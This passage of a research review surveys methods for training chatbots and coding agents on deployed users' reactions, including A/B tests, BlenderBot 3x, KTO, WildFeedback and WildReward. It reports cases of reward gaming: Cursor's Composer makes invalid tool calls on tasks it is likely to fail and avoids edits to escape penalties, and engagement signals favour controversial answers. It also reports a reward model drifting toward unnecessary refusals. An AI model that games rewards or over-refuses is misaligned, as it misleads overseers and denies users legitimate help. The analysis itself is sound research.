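In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they detect a dissatisfied follow-up, and they give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the 3.13 percent is a relative drop and the starting rate was close to the 46 percent pushback rate in the *SWE-chat* logs, the new rate would be about 44.6 percent. Composer also responded 10.3 percent faster, which may account for some of the improvement, since adding one second of delay on Chai shortened conversations.

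The post also describes two ways Composer gamed its reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples where Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

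Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to spot, because real users have work to do and won't put up with it. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but both cases of gaming arose because the reward didn't capture it. Cursor noticed the second case from the editing rate, which it was monitoring separately. A drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is more convincing when edits also survive longer, as they did in the A/B test, although edits contribute to Composer's reward too.

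Clicks raise the same problem. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches to shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Updating it daily with rewards based on clicks increased the click rate in a ten-day test, as one would expect. In a separate 30-day test of the whole system, orders rose by 10.3 percent. The rise in orders is better evidence than clicks that shoppers found the suggestions useful, but it doesn't show how much the daily updates contributed.

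### When a better model gets harder requests

Even with an independent measure of success, a live test can favour the worse model, because users change what they ask for depending on the answers they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90 percent of routine requests, but the second writes excellent drafts far more often. It also succeeds on 70 percent of difficult emails, compared with 30 percent for the first.

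In Li's example, users who get an excellent draft try something difficult next, while users who get a merely usable one make another routine request. In the second round, the better model therefore receives mostly difficult requests and succeeds 72 percent of the time, while the weaker one receives mostly routine requests and succeeds 83 percent of the time. An A/B test that counted usable drafts would rank the weaker model higher, even though the better one would score higher if both received the same requests.

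The same mechanism lets a model raise its score by steering users towards easy requests. Li recommends reporting what users asked for and how well each model did on each kind of task. Han and colleagues did part of this. They broke down their results by use and found that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

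## Chatbots retrained on conversations with their own users

A chatbot that learns from its users changes the conversations it will learn from next, much as Alexa's rewrites changed its logs. Studying this requires retraining a model on conversations with its own users, preferably more than once, and few groups outside companies have had enough users to try. Most published attempts date from 2019 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But later work has run into several of the same problems.

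### The self-feeding chatbot

In 2019 Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding chatbot", a small-talk bot that learned from its users in two ways. After each user message, a classifier scored the user's satisfaction with the conversation from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.5, the user's message became an example of what the bot should say at that point in a conversation. If it was below 0.5, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said. The classifier detected most dissatisfied users.

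In one conversation, a worker asked about the bot's last mistake, and the bot replied that it had a toothpick business. The worker objected, and when the bot asked for advice, wrote that it should have "told me about a recent mistake". This advice became a training example for the bot's second task, predicting the advice a user would give at that point. Only the objection is implicit verbal feedback, because the bot had asked for the advice.

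The researchers periodically retrained the bot on its original data and everything it had collected since. The bot chose its replies from about 128,000 lines that people had written. In tests, it had to pick which of 20 candidate replies a person had really given, so random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time.

| Training data | Accuracy with 20,000 human examples | Accuracy with 131,000 human examples |
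|---|---|---|
| Conversations between people only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus 60,000 replies from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| Plus 60,000 pieces of advice | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Plus both | 39.7% | 46.3% |
| Plus 32,000 of the bot's own replies that seemed to satisfy users | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| Plus 33,000 of the bot's own replies, unfiltered | 19.3% | 39.0% |

Learning from users helped much less when the bot already had many examples of conversations between people. The bot scored 39.1 percent when trained on 60,000 of these examples alone, about the same as when trained on 20,000 of them plus 120,000 examples from its users. Three examples from users therefore helped roughly as much as one from a conversation between two people.

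About 20,000 pieces of advice improved the bot as much as 60,000 imitated replies, even though nearly half the advice, such as "answer the question about having children!", would not have worked as a reply. The advice was more useful because each piece addressed a mistake the bot had just made. In one test, the researchers retrained the bot halfway through collecting 40,000 pieces, so that the second half addressed newer mistakes. This raised accuracy from 36.7 to 37.1 percent, a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. The result fits Cursor's later argument for updating its coding agent within hours.

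Training the bot on its own replies made it worse, even when the researchers used a classifier to keep only those that seemed to satisfy users. The classifier could not reliably identify excellent replies, so many of those it kept were probably mediocre. The test also measured whether the bot chose what a person would say, and its own replies were often poor examples of that.

The users were paid workers told to talk as they would to someone they had just met. Also, in small talk, either side could say almost any of the lines. But a chatbot that writes notices should not learn to say "No, it's Tuesday, not Thursday" because a user once said it. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that imitation may not work when the two sides have different roles, though they expect advice to remain usable.

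Sreedhar, Ni and Reddy (2020) reused the same data in *Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback* and found that raw advice can also harm a better bot. The stronger of their two bots scored 69.94 percent on a similar test without the advice and 68.48 percent with it. They therefore trained one network to rewrite advice as a reply and a second to tell rewritten advice from real replies. The first was trained to produce rewrites that the second would classify as real replies. It also had to turn its rewrites back into the original advice, which discouraged changes in meaning.

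With rewritten advice, the stronger bot reached 75.96 percent. In a sample of 200 rewrites, about 73 percent were accurate. In a typical error, the network turned advice to reply with either yes or no into the reply "yes or no". Some of the gain may come from the large amount of other text the rewriting network had already learned from, rather than from the users. Jin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues later showed that current language models can do this rewriting without special training, by having models revise failed answers.

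### BlenderBot 3 and the public

Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for open-ended conversation, on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to collect conversations, retrain the model in large batches and release the data. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they chose a reason from a menu, and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

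Before the launch, the team had used paid workers to compare kinds of feedback. One smaller model gave good answers 33.2 percent of the time. Training on written comments raised this to 37.0 percent, and the better of two methods for learning from good-or-bad ratings raised it to 37.8 percent. Corrections to specific steps, such as a better search query, raised it to 42.0 percent, and combining these with the ratings raised it to 47.0 percent. A stronger model also gained less from comments than from ratings. The cause may have been the older method of learning from comments, which was based on the self-feeding chatbot, rather than a lack of information in the comments.

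*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the retrained model, BlenderBot 3x. The researchers had collected more than 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They analyzed about 228,000 conversations from the first 15 weeks. In that period, 31 percent of users rated at least one message, but only about 4.5 percent of the bot's messages got a rating.

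Xu and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of users were hostile or trying to provoke the bot. They counted a conversation as adversarial if safety software flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, a cutoff they call relatively arbitrary. By this rule, 26 percent of conversations were adversarial. A small trial before the press coverage attracted far fewer adversarial conversations, so the share also depends on how people hear about a chatbot.

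Xu and colleagues then had three paid raters judge samples of the bot's messages and took the majority view.

| User's reaction to the message | Share that raters judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No rating | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical or incorrect | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, rude or inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic or ignoring the user | 38.4% |

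Raters approved of about half the messages that users had disliked, when the reasons for the dislikes are weighted by how often users chose them. Some of the dislikes may have been careless or malicious, but the raters were outsiders and may have missed real faults. A thumbs-up was only weak evidence of quality, since raters also approved of most messages that got no rating.

### From ratings to a new model

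Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to label the many unrated messages as good or bad. They then trained the chatbot to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. They repeated the process three times with the full-size model. On a random sample of 213 new conversations, paid raters judged 85.3 percent of the original model's answers good, compared with 88.7, 90.9 and 94.4 percent after successive rounds.

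This improvement cannot all be attributed to users' feedback, because the reward model was also trained on about 23,000 labels from paid workers and on existing safety datasets. Trained only on users' ratings, it matched the workers' unanimous verdicts 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent when trained on the workers' labels. That comparison favours the workers' labels, because workers supplied the answers counted as correct in the test. Workers also judged the final models, so part of the improvement may reflect a closer fit to their preferences.

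The public also responded favourably, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from only 957 conversations. Thumbs-ups rose from 2.12 percent of the old model's messages to 3.47 percent of the new model's, and thumbs-downs fell from 1.63 to 1.40 percent.

The evidence from BlenderBot 3x is mostly about feedback buttons. Xu and colleagues used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the menu of reasons, but they left out the written comments and did not look for complaints or thanks in the conversations. They also trained a smaller version to imitate everything users wrote, much as the self-feeding chatbot imitated satisfied users. The reward model then rated 79.0 percent of its answers good, down from 82.9 percent. The public wrote many poor or abusive messages, so imitating all of them was unlikely to help.

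Training on the good-or-bad labels did not make the smaller version safer either. In the most adversarial conversations, its share of safe answers fell from 64.2 percent to 59.8 percent. The researchers raised that share above 99 percent by teaching the model to decline risky subjects and penalising it for declining harmless ones.

### Filtering hostile users

Before using the ratings, Xu and colleagues removed users whose ratings looked untrustworthy. The method comes from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* by Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), who tested it on simulated helpful users and trolls. The simulated users labelled 200 messages as safe or unsafe, about ten each, and a classifier learned from the labels.

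To find the trolls, the researchers divided the data into parts and trained a classifier on all but one of them. They compared its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels, then repeated this for every part. Since a single unexpected label may be an honest mistake, they removed all of a user's labels only if the user disagreed with the predictions too often. For other users, they removed just the labels that conflicted with the predictions.

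The final classifier had an error rate of 4 percent when all users were helpful. The rate rose to 31 percent when half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time. Removing suspicious labels one by one reduced it to 19 percent, and removing suspicious users as well reduced it to 12 percent. Perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong would have reduced it to 8 percent.

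The filters failed against trolls who sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21 percent without filtering and between 28 and 38 percent with the methods that judged whole users. Ju and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the classifier had no correctly labelled messages of this kind to learn from.

Taking a user's other messages into account made it easier to find low-quality ones in real data from BlenderBot 3, but this test covered only 527 messages. For BlenderBot 3x, filtering out some users raised the accuracy of the reward model trained on user ratings from 80.7 to 82.0 percent, a much smaller benefit than in the simulation. A filter based on disagreement can also remove honest people with unusual preferences, which matters more when users are rating matters of taste than when they are judging whether a message is abusive.

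### Choosing answers that people will reply to

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* used the same public conversations but ignored the ratings. Pang and colleagues tested whether simple facts about the user's next message could replace the ratings. Three of the signals were whether the user replied at all, replied with at least 5 words, or replied with at least 20. The others required a reply of at least 5 words that software classified as positive, not negative, or joyful. They set this minimum because the software classified very short messages poorly.

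For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier on 3.1 million of the bot's messages and what users did next. The 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate answers, and the classifier chose the one most likely to get the desired reaction. This changes which answer the user sees without changing the model.

Paid workers compared the chosen answers with BlenderBot's usual ones in 100 or 200 conversations per signal. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen answers won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5 judged the other qualities, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90 percent of the time.

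| How the answer was chosen | Lead over usual answers | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| BlenderBot's own probabilities | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
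| Reply not negative, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive reply, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful reply, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing the answers most likely to get any reply raised the share of controversial ones from 17 to 24.5 percent, and workers liked them no better than the usual answers. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial answers may provoke people into responding. Choosing answers likely to get a joyful reply halved the controversial share. With 200 answers per method, the halving is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase is less certain (p is about 0.06 in a simple test).

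Only the leads for joyful replies and for replies of 20 words or more were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Part of these leads may come from having 20 answers to choose from. The lead fell from 12 points to 7.5 for long replies and from 9.5 to 4 for joyful ones when the comparison was with answers chosen by BlenderBot's own probabilities, which required no user data.

Joy looks like the best signal in the table, by a standard that doesn't include accuracy. The workers were told to prefer answers that were sensible, engaging and friendly, so a signal that favours cheerful conversation should do well. Pang and colleagues also warn that avoiding controversy could keep a chatbot from discussing serious matters such as injustice. Meta's later experiment with hearts showed that training for a pleasant reaction can make answers less helpful. Judging whether current models appease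 users would require evidence about accuracy, which these comparisons don't provide.

### A picture game with a right answer

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), Chen, Gul and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model using only what people wrote to it during a game. A paid worker and the model saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The worker described three to five of them, often a few at a time, and the model had to select exactly those within 20 turns. Workers naturally reacted to its choices with messages such as "good" or "deselect the last one".

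After each round of about 330 games, an unmodified copy of the model labelled each action as received well or badly, based on the action and what the worker wrote next. It had no access to the correct shapes. In the most successful version, the researchers fine-tuned the model only on the positively labelled actions, then had people play with it again.

The share of games the model completed rose from 31 to 82 percent over six rounds. To check whether workers had become better at the game, the researchers brought back the original model during the last round. It completed 33 percent of its games, so almost all of the gain came from training. Pairs of people completed every game, so the model still had room to improve.

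By contrast, the self-feeding chatbot got worse when it learned from its own replies. Chen and colleagues used a much more capable model, and their task also made approval more informative. A player who wants a particular shape has little reason to praise the wrong one, while someone making small talk may politely continue after a dull reply. When the software labelled an action as well received, human annotators agreed more than 90 percent of the time, if neutral reactions are counted as positive.

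Adding the badly received actions to the training data did not help. Knowing that one selection was wrong gives the model little guidance, because many other selections remain possible. Complaints in ordinary chat may give more guidance, since they often contain the correction. Bad examples did help the smaller BlenderBot 3x model, whose answers overlapped more with expert-written ones when training also made bad answers less likely.

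The game had only one correct result, so the model could not win by flattering the player. But the model learned only this game, and Chen and colleagues think its other abilities probably declined. Kleine Buening and colleagues have since trained more general models on users' replies to other models and improved them on most of the benchmarks tested, so a model can benefit from this kind of training without having users of its own.

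### What happens after many rounds

More recent tests of repeated training mostly use simulated users, which cost less than real ones and don't drop out. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on existing feedback, then on a simulated user's reactions to the retrained model's answers. The model improved in both rounds with every method they tested. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would last.

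In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran such training for much longer. A small language model handled 30 shopping requests a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated customer reacted to each attempt. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge knew whether each purchase was right, the model's average test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

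When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. Including the customer's reaction in its input before it judged did not prevent the decline. Across five year-long runs, the average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate model, which did not change during a run, to judge the customers' reactions. Three of the five runs with one version of this judge collapsed after the first night. The shopping model then almost never completed a purchase, although completing one at all was most of what it learned in this shop. Before the collapse, it had bought nothing for some customers, who thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge counted their thanks as approval, and the model learned from one to three of these failures.

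A later version of the judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but all four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. These runs had learned from few failures, but also from few successes. The test somewhat favoured this judge because Kongsilp had seen the earlier collapse and then added polite thanks for failed attempts to the judge's training.

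In a second simulation, customers asked an agent to change bookings and orders but could not see whether it had done so. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Detecting satisfaction more accurately would not have solved this problem, because the customers did not know the agent had failed.

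## Training on public chat logs with feedback as a good-or-bad label

Researchers without a chatbot of their own can learn from real users' reactions because the public chat logs LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat contain both the chatbots' answers and what users wrote next. They look for follow-up messages that express approval or disapproval, label the preceding answers as good or bad, and train a model of their choice on the labeled answers.

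The users in these logs were reacting to other, older models. According to Liu and colleagues, Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, generated the answers in about 54 percent of the LMSYS conversations, and GPT models from 2023 generated those in WildChat. A newer model may no longer make the mistakes those users complained about and may make new ones. Comparable logs for newer models are hard to get, which Liu and colleagues describe as a problem for the whole line of research.

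Researchers can't show the new model's answers to the people in the logs, so they have to rely on annotators, LLM judges and reward models, which can only estimate what the original users would have thought. Logged answers are also useful training data even without feedback if they came from a better model than the one being trained. An improvement may then come mostly from imitating the better model rather than from the users' reactions.

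### Praised answers compared with random ones

Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted 173,859 cases of feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, of which only about one in 16 was positive. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and two versions of Pythia, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on 8,448 of the positive examples. All three were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant.

An annotator then compared 100 pairs of answers for each model without knowing which answer came from the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version won 69 percent of comparisons for the smallest model, 81.5 percent for the middle one and 77 percent for Mistral. GPT-4's judgments were similar. Two reward models also favored the fine-tuned Mistral, but both favored the original version of the smallest model, by differing margins. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that these reward models had learned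 to judge only answers from stronger models.

A base model often continues a question instead of answering it, so almost any chat data should help. To control for this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on the same number of random examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared the result with the original model.

| Judge | Random chats: wins over base model | Praised answers: wins over base model | Praised answers, then training on good and bad labels |
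|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B (reward model) | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (reward model) | 68% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 78% | 79% |

A model no better than the original would win 50 percent of comparisons with it. Fine-tuning on praised answers raised the win rate above 50 percent, and fine-tuning on random chats produced 70 to 89 percent of that gain. Praised answers did better by three to six percentage points with all three judges, which is some evidence that praise carries useful information. However, the two fine-tuned models were never compared directly, and no human rated the one trained on random chats.

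Praise may not explain the whole difference. Conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 in the full collection. If the random sample contained shorter conversations, the model trained on praise may have had more training on long ones.

### KTO and its loss

Fine-tuning only on praised answers leaves out the complaints, which make up most of the feedback. The usual way to train on both good and bad answers is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs pairs of better and worse answers to the same request. In a chat log, praised and criticised answers usually respond to different requests, so they don't form such pairs.

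Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point and are usually more sensitive to losses.

KTO first measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

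r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

It then calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. In the simplified form given in *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, the loss for each answer is

good answer: w₁ × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

bad answer: w₂ × σ(β(r − z))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The reference point z is the average of r over answers the new model would write. A praised answer therefore counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than is typical for the model's own answers. The constant β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much good and bad examples count.

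Suppose β and both weights are 1, and z stays at 0. Before training, r is 0 for every answer, so the water notice with the wrong day has a loss of 0.5. Halving its probability lowers the loss to 0.33, and cutting it to a ninth lowers the loss to 0.1. For an answer that drew thanks, doubling the probability lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.33. The loss curve flattens at both ends, so an answer whose probability has already changed greatly has little further influence on training.

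Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO by splitting annotated preference pairs and treating each answer as a separate example. It matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90 percent fewer good examples, which is encouraging for chat logs, where praise is scarce. But annotated datasets typically contain a good and a bad answer to the same request, even if KTO doesn't use the pairing. A chat log may contain a praised story and a criticised piece of code, but not both a good and a bad version of either.

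Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied KTO to the Mistral model they had already fine-tuned on praise. For bad examples, they used only messages that pointed out an error, with or without a correction, and discarded many of these to balance the data. The last column of the table shows a further gain of one to four points. They did not repeat the run with shuffled labels, so some of this gain may come from the extra training rather than the complaints.

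### The same recipe on a model that can already chat

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B with KTO on feedback from both logs, as a baseline for their own method. Vicuna-7B is a smaller relative of the model that wrote most of the LMSYS answers. GPT-4 scored the models' answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, scored out of 10. They used 500 questions from WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from the same source as WildChat and allows negative scores.

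| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| KTO on WildChat | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

Mistral improved, especially with WildChat, but Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for KTO. Scores for their other methods varied by about 1 to 3 points between runs on the same test, so Vicuna's 1.7-point drop with WildChat could be chance. Its 4.7-point drop with LMSYS-Chat-1M is less likely to be.

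These results fit the control with random chats. Vicuna had already learned to chat, so it could gain only from the feedback itself, and it gained almost nothing. Mistral had much more to learn from any reasonable conversation. Training on WildChat also beat training on LMSYS-Chat-1M in all four columns, perhaps because GPT models wrote better answers than Vicuna-13B. Some of the praised LMSYS requests were attempts to get around safety rules, which may also have contributed.

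Errors in finding the feedback probably weakened the results in both studies. Even so, this method helped Mistral much less than training it to imitate new answers from a stronger model.

### WildFeedback

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used complaints to create preference pairs. It goes beyond a good-or-bad label by using a summary of what the user wanted to help produce the better answer. The paper appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, but its models date from 2024.

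The researchers first adapted the SPUR rubric to nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and had GPT-4o look for them in user messages from 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn. GPT-4o found satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582. At most 12.8 percent of conversations contained either, far fewer than the third or more that Don-Yehiya and colleagues' software found. GPT-4o agreed with human experts moderately well on dissatisfaction (kappa 0.50) and better on satisfaction (0.69), about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

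For each piece of feedback, GPT-4o then summarised what the user seemed to prefer, such as short and direct answers. Each preference pair used the conversation up to the criticised answer as the request, and the criticised answer as the worse response. GPT-4o wrote the better response with the summary in its instructions. Since some users want harmful content, GPT-4o was also instructed to respond safely, and OpenAI's moderation software removed some conversations. This produced 20,281 pairs.

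Unlike the worse answer in each pair, the better one takes account of the user's wishes and comes from a newer model. A second version of the dataset avoids the difference in models by having the model to be trained write both answers, one with the summary and one without. Smaller models often failed to follow the summary, and GPT-4o, when shown the user's wishes, preferred only about half of their supposedly better answers. Shi and colleagues discarded the pairs that failed this test, leaving between 9,194 and 11,509 for each model.

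They fine-tuned three small chat models on the better answers, then trained them on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they did the same with UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose requests come from collections of instructions. In that dataset, GPT-4o picked the better answer without using any user's reaction. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, corrected for LLM judges' tendency to favour long answers.

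| Further training | Phi 3 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| UltraFeedback, answers from GPT-4o | 32.5% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| WildFeedback, better answers from GPT-4o | 34.9% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| UltraFeedback, model's own answers | 27.2% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| WildFeedback, model's own answers | 29.0% | 30.1% | 42.6% |

Both datasets helped a great deal. WildFeedback was ahead in five of the six comparisons, usually by about two points, and in all six on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. Shi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say their models consistently beat those trained on UltraFeedback, because UltraFeedback won three of the six AlpacaEval comparisons without the correction for length.

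The lead is also hard to attribute to feedback. WildFeedback's requests are real conversations averaging 929 tokens, while UltraFeedback's average 159. A model may benefit from training on long, realistic requests whether or not anyone complained about the answers. WildFeedback lacks a control model trained on the same WildChat requests without a summary of the user's wishes.

Shi and colleagues also tried to measure whether the models did what users had asked for. They grouped the requests and preferences in held-out conversations into 70 clusters, chose the ten most typical examples from each, and removed duplicates and nonsensical tasks. For each of the remaining 540 cases, GPT-4o compared two models' answers, with or without a checklist of the user's summarised preferences.

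When the judge had no checklist, the LLaMA 3 model trained on WildFeedback with GPT-4o's answers beat the one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5 percent of cases and lost in 38.8 percent. With 540 cases, that gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 in a simple test). When the judge had a checklist, the WildFeedback model's win rate rose to 50.8 percent.

A checklist gives the judge information about the particular user, which ordinary benchmarks lack. But GPT-4o wrote the summaries, wrote the training answers that followed such summaries, and then used the summaries to judge the test. A model trained on this data therefore has an advantage in the test even where the summaries misread what users wanted. The verdicts are also uncertain, since GPT-4o agreed with human experts 57 percent of the time and the experts agreed with each other only 63 percent.

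### WildReward

A reward model trained on logged answers can also score new ones, so a chatbot can train on its own answers rather than being limited to those in the logs. Peng and colleagues did this with WildReward, their reward model trained on graded reactions from WildChat.

Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to sort each follow-up message into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 follow-ups, the model had labelled 17 percent negative and only 1 percent positive. They therefore counted relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement. They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because each was similar in meaning to a positive message at most two turns away. A check of 20 of these messages supported the relabelling in 18 cases. They dropped the remaining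 neutral messages.

Because explicit praise is so rare, most of WildReward's positive labels must come from users who continued on the same subject. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would count some of these messages as negative because they ask for missing detail, so the choice of definition affects tens of thousands of labels.

The four remaining categories became grades 1 to 4. The model estimates the probabilities that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the correct outcomes. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the true grade is 3, the correct outcomes had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, so the loss is about 0.90. This method uses the order of the grades without requiring the step from rejection to correction to be as large as the step from engagement to praise.

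Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models trained mostly on preference pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one written in a more appealing style, the larger WildReward scored 69.7 percent, compared with 62.8 for the best of the others. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0 percent and beat only one of the eight. Its confidence was unusually accurate. It chose the better answer 87 percent of the time on the half of RM-Bench's normal questions where its two scores differed most.

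Relabelling unjustified complaints about refusals made the smaller model far better at preferring proper refusals, but its accuracy at preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless fell from 97.0 to 72.0 percent. Changing a few hundred labels had made the model much more likely to favour refusals in general, including unnecessary ones.

Peng and colleagues tested WildReward by using it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone extensive preference training, on 20,000 requests from another dataset. In the offline version, the chatbot wrote four answers to each request before training began. WildReward scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. In the online version, the chatbot wrote eight new answers to each request during training, so the pairs reflected its changing behaviour.

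| Training | Maths (GSM8K) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Offline, WildReward | 84.3 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| Online, ArmoRM | 86.7 | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| Online, WildReward | 87.9 | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

Offline training produced almost no improvement. Peng and colleagues suggest that as the chatbot changed, the fixed answers no longer resembled what it wrote. The online version also had twice as many answers to choose from, which may explain some of the difference.

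WildReward clearly outperformed ArmoRM, an older reward model, in the closest thing to a control for users' feedback. This is better evidence than a gain over an untrained base model, because the chatbot could already chat and both reward models scored the same kind of material. But ArmoRM is built on Llama 3 and WildReward on the newer Qwen3, so some of the advantage may come from a better starting model. Comparing WildReward with a Qwen3 reward model trained on annotated preference pairs would settle this. Also, the largest gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an LLM judges which answer is better.

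### Keywords that adjust a user's memory

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses follow-up messages without retraining the chatbot. Its system, VARS, stores preferences a user has expressed, such as wanting type hints in code, and adds the most relevant ones to the chatbot's instructions. Two lists of numbers for each user, one lasting and one reset every session, influence which preferences VARS selects.

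VARS uses a simple rule to score each follow-up message from −1 to 1. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" lower the score, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" raise it. If the message differs greatly in meaning from the previous request, the score moves closer to zero because the user may have changed the subject. A good score makes VARS more likely to select similar preferences for that user again, and a bad score makes it less likely.

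In a test with 60 simulated users and 60 sessions each, VARS completed 55.2 percent of tasks. The same system without the user-specific numbers completed 52.0 percent and ran out of turns in 44.3 percent of sessions, compared with 26.4 percent for VARS. A chatbot with no memory completed 54.3 percent of tasks, so most of the benefit came from undoing the harm of selecting too many preferences or the wrong ones. The simulated users also typed less with VARS, at 194 tokens per session compared with 233.

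Matching keywords takes little computation, but like the hand-written patterns in the 2019 chatbot study, it misses complaints phrased in other words. For instance, "No, it's Tuesday, not Thursday" contains none of the example keywords above. A language model playing the user may also complain in more predictable words than a person would. Mistakes do less damage here than in the other methods because a misread message affects only what the chatbot remembers about one user and doesn't change the model for everyone else.

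## Training on public chat logs with what the user said was wrong

A good-or-bad label records that the user rejected the water notice, but not that the day should have been Tuesday. Liu and colleagues tested whether chat logs are more useful for training when what the user said was wrong is included. Labels alone had barely improved Vicuna, a model that could already chat.

### New answers with and without the complaint

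For each criticised answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote one replacement guided by the complaint and another based only on the request. Both should be better than the original because GPT-4o-mini is the stronger model, so only the difference between the two replacements shows what the complaint added.

A reward model then compared answers to 1,000 criticised requests from each log. It made each comparison once with the complaint included and once with only the request.

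| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, request only | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite guided by complaint beats original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
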